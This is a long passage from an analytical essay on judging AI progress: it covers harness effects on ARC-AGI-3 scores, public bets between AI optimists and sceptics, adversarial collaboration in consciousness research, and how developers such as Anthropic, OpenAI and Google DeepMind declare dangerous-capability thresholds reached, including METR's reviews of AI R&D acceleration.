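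In May the foundation studied 160 recorded attempts by newer models, which still scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributes the failures to the models' reasoning. In one game Opus 4.7 discovered that one key rotated a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined these actions to paint the target pattern. GPT-5.5 kept mistaking games for old ones such as Breakout and Tetris. In another game Opus won the first level while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, then carried the mistake into the second level, where it got stuck.

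All this seemed to confirm that the models could not cope with novelty. Then GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. OpenAI's staff were puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics was so bad at puzzle games, so they looked at the harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what they found.

The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 42 grids of 4,096 cells each. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old messages instead of losing them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and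 it wrote a sixth as much text.

That makes the failures in May harder to interpret. A model that forgets its conclusions after each move might well keep reconsidering whether the game is Tetris. But forgetting doesn't explain why Opus held on to a wrong theory, so the models probably had real weaknesses as well. The foundation had argued in its March paper that the test format wasn't holding models back, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97% on one game with a custom harness. That result shows that a model can succeed in the format with help, but not that the format does no harm.

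### Which score is the model's own

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize replied that it uses standard settings, not provider-specific ones, to keep comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results for two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

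| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The last three Standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 97.7% for Fable comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. That list doesn't name the harness, but its figures for the other recent models match their adapter scores.

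OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, declared the benchmark saturated at 99.9%. Many people then compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That comparison lowered the standard, because the two models took the test under different conditions. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still an eightfold increase in two months.

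There is a reasonable case that 62.7% is the model's own score. Everyone gets the same harness, so differences between scores should come from the models. The foundation also argues that a truly general system shouldn't need special help with new tasks. And the adapter clearly accounts for much of the higher score. According to TNW, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort without the adapter. If the model writes little or no private reasoning at that setting, preserving its reasoning can't explain much of the gain, and the better record of past moves presumably does.

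The case for 99.9% starts from the fact that no model can get a score without a harness. A network remembers nothing between requests, so some software has to carry information from one move to the next, and the Standard harness does this too. The foundation distrusted harnesses because people can build their own solutions into them, which is a fair complaint about some harnesses. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that makes models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Unchanged models using this harness got about 99% on the public games, with a stronger model making a second attempt wherever the first had gone badly.

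The adapter contains no such strategy. It gives the model the memory that OpenAI's models normally have. A person who had to play with amnesia would also do badly, and the result wouldn't measure how well people learn games. Astra also seems to have found a strategy like Zeng and colleagues' on its own. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote down game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning with them.

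The 99.9% score is the better answer to whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games. Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability requires only reliable success under one set of conditions, and the adapter is unremarkable. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models, but it isn't neutral either. Gemini 4 Argon trails Claude Fable 5.2 by 31 points with the Standard harness, but when models use adapters, less than three points separate the three newest in the table. Much of the Standard score must therefore reflect how well a model works from its own notes.

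### After ARC-AGI-3

The foundation announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier. The best score in the ARC-AGI-3 contest was 72.56%. These systems must run offline on modest hardware and are built specially for ARC, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability than those of ordinary commercial models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry whose agents kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the guesses they had ruled out. Frieder attributes the entry's success to many design and training choices together rather than to any single component.

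ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months if the adapter scores count. *Summits and Goalposts*, written when models still scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3, judged the series progressive because each version identifies in advance which abilities are missing. That judgment is too generous, because a list of missing abilities becomes a prediction only when it specifies what will happen to systems that lack them, or what will follow when a system passes. The claim about bigger language models made such a prediction and was largely right. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also argued that how well models reason depends on how much they already know about a subject, which implies that they should struggle with unfamiliar games. Less than six months later, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

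The foundation could answer that OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games, as it suspects developers did with the earlier puzzles. Outsiders can't rule this out. But to make the suspicion testable, the foundation would now have to predict that Astra will do badly on new games of other kinds. There is some evidence against that prediction even from an earlier model. OpenAI's account of the harness problem mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. This is only a partial test, because the game explains its rules in words.

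Work on ARC-AGI-4 was already under way in July, before ARC-AGI-3 had been beaten, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Faisal reports that the foundation aims to launch the new version in the first quarter of 2027, and that it will test an "invention gap" with tasks that can't be solved without new ideas.

This could turn out to be a bigger change than the earlier ones. Chollet's stopping condition concerned tasks that are easy for ordinary people, and ordinary people may not be able to produce new ideas on demand in a 90-minute session at a testing centre. If they can't, the new test will no longer show a gap between machines and people in general. The designers will also have to explain why a proof of a famous open problem doesn't count as invention. According to Faisal, they think AI can produce such proofs by exhaustive work once somebody has stated the problem formally.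 If they are right, systems that prove hard theorems should fail at easy tasks where nobody has stated the problem, and should keep failing as they get better at theorems. If the foundation publishes the test with human scores and a prediction like this, the revision will be fair, whether or not the prediction comes true.

### Responsible scepticism

By late 2026 some sceptics had stopped arguing about what AI can do and were arguing about how fast it would change the world. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls his version of this "responsible AI scepticism". Sceptics of this kind accept that progress is rapid. They don't dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, deny abilities the systems have or are clearly about to have, or confidently predict that the technology will soon stop improving. They also don't assume that human abilities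 depend on a mysterious mechanism that no machine could copy.

Williams doubts that AI will automate its own development within a few years, quickly surpass people at nearly everything and transform the world soon afterwards. One of his reasons is that such dramatic things rarely happen, so the evidence for them should be very strong. But he concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that the best of them show at most that the believers are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

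A critic who used to say that the technology was about to hit a wall is making a new claim by saying that progress will be slower than the enthusiasts think, and should say so. Someone who always expected steady progress hasn't changed position. In either case, the claim can be as empty as "it doesn't really understand" if it never comes with a date.

Williams gives an example of sceptics who did commit themselves. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so in July 2025. The forecasters were badly wrong, and because they had given a number and a date, nobody had to argue about it.

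## Agreeing on the test before the result

Two people who bet against each other have to agree on a test, a pass mark and a judge before either knows who will win. A forecaster who gives a number and a date doesn't have to agree on terms with anyone, and can only be wrong about what happens.

### Five pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that image generators would soon learn to follow complicated descriptions. DALL-E 2, then the best-known generator, usually drew the right objects but combined them wrongly. A reader called Vitor replied that such systems lacked an "actual internal world model" and that fixing the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with every human mental ability. The two bet $100 on Alexander's prediction.

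Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of a bet Scott Alexander made about AI image generators. On 1 June 2025, the best available generator would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. If he and his opponent disagreed about the result, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

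Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed on three prompts. Readers protested, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had its staff grade the pictures. They passed Imagen on one prompt. The bell looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim. In January 2024 Surge AI passed DALL-E 3 on two prompts. On the final day of the bet, GPT-4o got all five right, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

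The procedure worked, since Alexander had to keep to the terms even though he turned out to be right. But the pass mark was lenient. A generator that gets any one picture right only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries at a prompt, and about a 77% chance of doing that for at least three of five prompts.

Gary Marcus, the critic who had welcomed Apple's paper on reasoning models, accepted the verdict but disputed what it showed. Alexander had said the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality", the ability to build a whole scene correctly from its parts. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus argues that success on five published prompts can't show that, because developers can train on anything published. He asked GPT-4o for an image of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, and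 it failed four times in a row.

Marcus had made much the same objection in June 2022 and had stayed out of the bet because of it, so he was not changing his criteria after the result. Before the result was in, Surge AI's founder, Chen, also questioned in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* how well the bet measured image understanding. Memorised prompts probably don't explain the win, though, because GPT-4o also handled a new scene of similar difficulty. By Marcus's own account, it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a frisbee with a basketball balanced on it, each in the requested colour. Alexander admits that it failed on a harder prompt of his own.

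The two men therefore agree about nearly every picture but disagree about what the pictures are evidence for. The bet determined who owed $100 but not what the win meant, because Alexander and Vitor had never agreed that drawing these scenes would demonstrate understanding. Alexander thinks "real understanding" is just matching deeper patterns, but someone with Vitor's original view could pay the $100 and conclude that the scenes hadn't required a world model. Alexander asked Vitor for the money but didn't report whether Vitor had changed his mind.

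### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus has a bet of his own with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by then:

- follow a new film, and answer questions about it
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything
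- master almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

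Both men in this bet agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They don't say what seven would show, though seven is a likely score because the three prize-level tasks are much harder than most of the others. An AI that completed every task except those three would lose the bet for Brundage, and people would still argue about whether it was general.

A panel that Marcus and Brundage both accept will judge their bet, with broad discretion. It must decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried it. Brundage therefore won't lose just because no company saw money in a task, but the judges will have to decide what a system nobody has built could have done. Marcus and Brundage have since clarified some terms. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns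 about the proof task, they softened it to cover only proofs that rely on already formalised mathematics, and they defined success as 20 papers out of 20. They made these changes openly, before anyone had a result.

Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. At those odds, a bettor who cares only about money needs to be at least 91% sure of winning. But both men have promised to donate their stakes to charity whoever wins, so Brundage risks only the choice of charity and some of his reputation. Forecasters were far less confident than Brundage. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance of winning at 17%, although a related forecast put the chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030 at 96%.

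The bet is still open. On 2 September 2026 Marcus, one of the bettors, put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. That count now looks too low. GPT-6 Astra, released the next day, learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the median person on nearly every level. Those games are simpler than most commercial ones, so the panel could still find that Astra falls short of "almost any new video game". The final count depends heavily on how strictly the panel reads words like "almost any".

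### The Turing test by 2029

The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2002 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the winner's charity (Kapor, 2002, *Bet 1*).

Turing left out most of the details of his test, so Kurzweil (2002) supplied them in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each chat for two hours with each of four candidates, three people and a computer. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the people. GPT-4.5's success in 2025 came in five-minute chats, so it doesn't decide this bet.

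A committee of three, with one member for each bettor and one neutral member, chooses the judges and writes the detailed procedures. Kapor and Kurzweil also wrote down in advance when the general rules may change, which few people who argue about changing standards have done. The rules may change only if they prove inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's intent.

They didn't specify how many trials the computer has to pass, though each session has at least three. Judges who couldn't tell a perfect imitation from the three people would rank all four more or less at random, so the imitation would sometimes come third or last and fail. The required number of passes could therefore decide the bet, and the committee should choose it before the first trial.

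So far, having detailed terms for his bet seems to have made Kurzweil more careful. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test in 2014, he had an incentive to claim victory. Instead, he found the program lacking and published a transcript of his own chat with it, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Forecasters now expect him to win. The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) stood at 85% in October 2025.

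Under the rules, a computer that passes will have demonstrated human-level intelligence, but only Kapor and Kurzweil agreed to that. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes people who think LLMs haven't passed the Turing test from people who think they have passed and still aren't intelligent. A win for Kurzweil might persuade some of the first group, but it would give the second no reason to change their minds, since they already think passing isn't enough to show intelligence.

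### The price of being surprised

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed about whether progress would be gradual or come in sudden jumps. They looked for an event whose probability they disagreed on, and chose whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put his own probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%.

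No money was at stake. Christiano said that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit if it happened. A bit is a factor of two in probability:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1

If AI systems hadn't reached gold-medal standard, Christiano would have earned only log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or 0.13 bits, because both men had expected that outcome. They did reach it in July 2025, so Yudkowsky earned the bit. If the two probabilities followed from the men's views, an observer who had started with even odds between those views should then have moved to two to one in favour of Yudkowsky's. But Yudkowsky had also thought the medal unlikely, and someone who had said 50% would have beaten his 16% by 1.6 bits.

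Christiano and Yudkowsky were less careful about the wording. Christiano had earlier said 4% for the end of 2025, then moved to 8% after looking at past problems and medal cut-offs. He explained in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he meant an AI built before the 2025 contest. Yudkowsky's credit would have been two bits if scored against the 4%. Yudkowsky complained that the official version of the challenge required the AI to be open source, which could make a forecast fail even if the ability existed. OpenAI's winning model was not open source, so it would not have met that requirement.

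*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* asked how winning such bets could get people to change their beliefs. Christiano had tried one answer by writing beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. (Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.) He can't be held to that estimate, but he stated what the result would mean to him before he had any reason to play it down. None of the three bets includes anything as definite.

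### Rivals who design one experiment

Scientists with competing theories can design an experiment together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who popularised the method, called it adversarial collaboration. Both sides agree on what to measure, state in advance what their theories predict and which results would count against them, and let people with no stake in either theory collect the data. They commit to publishing the results, whichever side they favour.

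The largest example concerns consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it to many other areas. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is the way a system's parts affect one another as a whole, and the theory's supporters locate this mainly at the back of the brain. The Cogitate Consortium showed 256 people clearly visible pictures of faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity by three methods. It published the results in *Nature* in April 2025.

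| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what the person sees? | The back of the brain is enough | The front carries it too | The front carried the kind of picture, but not some details, such as which way a face was turned |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture, at the back | A burst at the front when the picture appears and another when it goes | Activity at the back lasted; the front mostly lacked the second burst |
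| Which areas act in step? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Front and back, briefly | Some brief coordination between front and back; none that lasted within the back |

Each theory got something right, but each also failed a prediction that its own supporters had agreed would count against it if it failed.

Neither side gave up its theory. Stanislas Dehaene, the leading defender of the workspace theory, suggested that the second burst might be missing because people weren't paying attention to the blank screen that followed a picture. Supporters of integrated information theory suggested that the recordings covered too little of the back of the brain to detect the coordination they expected, and stressed that the back did seem to be enough. Either explanation could be correct. But both sides could have raised these problems when designing the experiment, so an explanation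 offered afterwards deserves less weight until it leads to a new test.

After the consortium presented its first results in 2023, 124 researchers from outside it signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had tested predictions that some of the theory's supporters happened to make, and that these didn't follow from its core ideas. If they were right, confirming every prediction would have done little to support the theory. Marcus had similarly doubted that five pictures could show compositionality. Neither he nor the letter's signers had helped design the tests they criticized.

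At the same event in 2023, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a prominent supporter of integrated information theory, conceded a 1998 bet with the philosopher David Chalmers and gave him a case of wine. Koch had bet that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. After conceding, he offered to bet on the next 25 years.

The argument over whether LLMs can plan was close to an adversarial collaboration, though nobody arranged it, and the sceptics changed their views somewhat when the results came in. It probably helped that the test addressed the claim so directly, since a valid plan for a new task is an instance of planning. Tests of consciousness are less direct, because a burst of activity at the front of the brain is at best a sign of it.

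### A panel to recognise general intelligence

Under the partnership that OpenAI and Microsoft began in 2019, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so billions of dollars depended on how AGI was defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts that a 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to systems able to earn the early investors their maximum profit, about $100 billion. That criterion is easier to check, but it measures a system's earning potential rather than its cognitive abilities.

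On 28 October 2025 the companies announced a procedure instead. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. If the panel verified the claim, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then rather than in 2030 (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement didn't say who would sit on the panel, how the companies would choose them or what definition of AGI they would apply.

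The heads of both companies had already dismissed AGI, the idea the panel was supposed to rule on. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. Altman and his chief scientist also said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but instead of agreeing on a test first, they would "define what that means" when the time came.

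The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged, but on 27 April they amended the agreement again. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence to the models runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention the panel. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and notes that The Verge does too.

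The companies never found out whether experts could have agreed. They replaced a question about intelligence with dates and a cap on payments, which both sides' accountants can check. That was sensible for a contract, because the companies only needed to know who would pay whom and for how long.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra qualified as AGI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Six months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft's share of the revenue would have depended on the panel's answer. Under the April terms, OpenAI owes Microsoft the same amount whether or not Brockman is right.

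## How dangerous-capability thresholds have been declared reached

OpenAI and Microsoft could stop asking whether a system was AGI because dates and amounts were enough for their contract. A developer can't so easily drop the question of whether its new model could help someone build a biological weapon, because it must decide whether to release the model, and how strong its safeguards should be, while the evidence is incomplete.

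The leading AI developers publish policies that set dangerous-capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they plan stronger safeguards. Some laws now require such policies. A developer may announce that it has decided to treat a threshold as reached without having established whether the model has that ability.

### How much proof is enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that value judgements are part of science itself. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. He thought scientists should demand much more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake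 about the drug could kill people.

Richard Jeffrey gave the main reply in 1956. He said that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same hypothesis matters to many decisions, and a mistake is more serious in some than in others, so the scientist can't assign it a single degree of seriousness. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 5%. Jeffrey answered that being 5% confident of something doesn't require accepting any further hypothesis.

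Jeffrey's division of labour would suit AI thresholds well. Testers would publish the probability that a model has reached a threshold, and executives or regulators would decide how to respond. In practice, the testers and executives usually work for the same company, which publishes the decision without the probability.

The decision itself can follow a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, C the cost of needless safeguards and L the loss from missing a real danger. A developer that adds safeguards wastes C if the model is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. A developer that doesn't add them has an expected loss of pL. Safeguards are the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

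p > C / (C + L).

If L is twenty times C, the trigger is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At that probability, the developer should add safeguards even though the model is about 95% likely not to need them. The trigger rises to 17% if L is five times C and falls to 1% if L is a hundred times C.

A company that applies the rule using only its own share of C and L will probably set the trigger too high, because it bears most of C, in slower releases and annoyed customers, while other people would suffer most of L. If L is actually 20 times C but the company counts only a quarter of L, it will wait until the probability reaches 17%.

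The rule also explains why a failed test may not be enough to justify weaker safeguards. Suppose a developer initially puts the probability that its model is dangerous at 20%, and the model fails a test that a harmless model would fail 95% of the time. If the testing was thorough enough that a dangerous model would fail only 10% of the time, the probability drops to 2.6% and the developer can do without the safeguards. If a dangerous model would fail half the time, the probability only drops to about 12%, well above the trigger.

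### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

Four decisions from 2025 and early 2026 show how developers have applied dangerous-capability thresholds. The wording of each threshold comes from the company's policy, and the evidence comes from the announcements and technical reports published with each model.

| Developer and model | Threshold, in brief | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Non-experts wrote much better plans with the model | Not ruled out |
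| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Nothing definitive | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Significantly assists high-impact cyberattacks, cutting their cost tenfold or more | Strong results on tests of hacking skill | Early warning reached, threshold not reached |
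| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Removes bottlenecks to cyber operations, by automating whole attacks or the discovery and use of serious flaws | Passed the company's warning tests, but nothing definitive on whole attacks | Treated as reached, as a precaution |

Anthropic's evidence included a small trial in which people without expertise wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The trial doesn't show that any of them could have carried out their plans. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold, but could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore applied safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include software that blocks dangerous conversations and stronger protection against theft of the model.

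OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs for its user. A month earlier, the company had written that it expected its coming models to reach "High" capability in biology. It then classed the agent at that level, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Someone who reads only the label would think OpenAI had found that ability.

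Google DeepMind has an extra step, an early warning that a later version of a model might reach the threshold within months, so the company can start preparing before it has to decide. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The company can still restrict a model for that reason, but outsiders have no stated commitment to hold it to.

None of the four findings established that a model had the dangerous ability. This is acceptable under the decision rule, because a developer that waited for proof would be treating needless safeguards as about as bad as a catastrophe. But once a developer has added safeguards, it has little reason to keep testing whether they were needed, so the finding on a model can stay at "not ruled out" permanently.

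### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has a much fuller public record. The worry is that AI systems that speed up AI research would make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner, perhaps before anyone could prepare for it.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if progress accelerates dramatically, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice both the rate it would have had without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it had sustained without that help. Automated research must also plausibly be a substantial part of the reason, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

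Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If "effective" training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold at double the rate, because the ninefold increase would happen twice.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall rate of AI progress is much harder than doubling what each researcher gets done. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so algorithms might have to improve two to three times as fast for the overall rate to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed. Researchers would then have to do four to nine times as much work. These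 assumptions are rough, but they show why a survey in which staff say that AI has doubled their output is no evidence that the threshold has been met.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate because the survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

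A saturated test can't show that a model is below a capability threshold. *wunan's shortform* quotes Hjalmar Wijk of METR complaining that all the tests of research ability in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.5 were close to saturation.

Attention then moved from what one model could do to how quickly models were improving. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single index and compares how steeply scores rose before and after a chosen date. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses figures from April 2026 that put the acceleration at 1.86 times or 4.28 times, depending on the date chosen. The higher figure rested largely on the two months of progress between Opus 4.6 and a model called Mythos Preview.

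### METR's two reviews

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speedup of more than two seemed plausible.

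METR read the private version and published two reviews on 5 November. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. It is hard to be confident either way when the figure is so close to the threshold.

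The second review covered progress up to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

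The interval includes 2, so the measurement can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's comparison also differs from the one in the policy. Researchers were already using some AI tools in 2024 and 2025, which would make the acceleration look smaller than it was. On the other hand, Anthropic may have sustained a faster rate during part of that period than its overall average, and the policy uses the fastest sustained rate.

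METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up its competitors. That is a reasonable concern, especially if the danger is that AI progress is too fast, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

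Readers of the public version drew different conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the threshold had already been crossed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised by the result but was surprised that so many others were. He notes that Anthropic's estimate had been about 1.7 before the data included its newer internal models. Anyone who could test only released models would therefore have underestimated the acceleration.

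### Met, on expected progress

Anthropic described the threshold in its filings to the US securities regulator as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened once and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones.

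The day before, Anthropic had concluded in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

A good argument for counting expected progress is that benchmark scores measure research that has already happened, so a developer that waits for two years of progress to show up in a single year's scores will act too late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. METR listed forecasts among the material it could not describe.

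The declaration's consequences are also unclear. The policy requires a full outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. It is uncertain whether this requirement applies if the company's overall progress has crossed the threshold but no particular model has. Anthropic also plans to log and analyse all its critical AI development and to fund ambitious security research. It had already met one related goal by October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by developing an internal method that finds ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as outside volunteers do.

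None of this obliged the company to stop, but on 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

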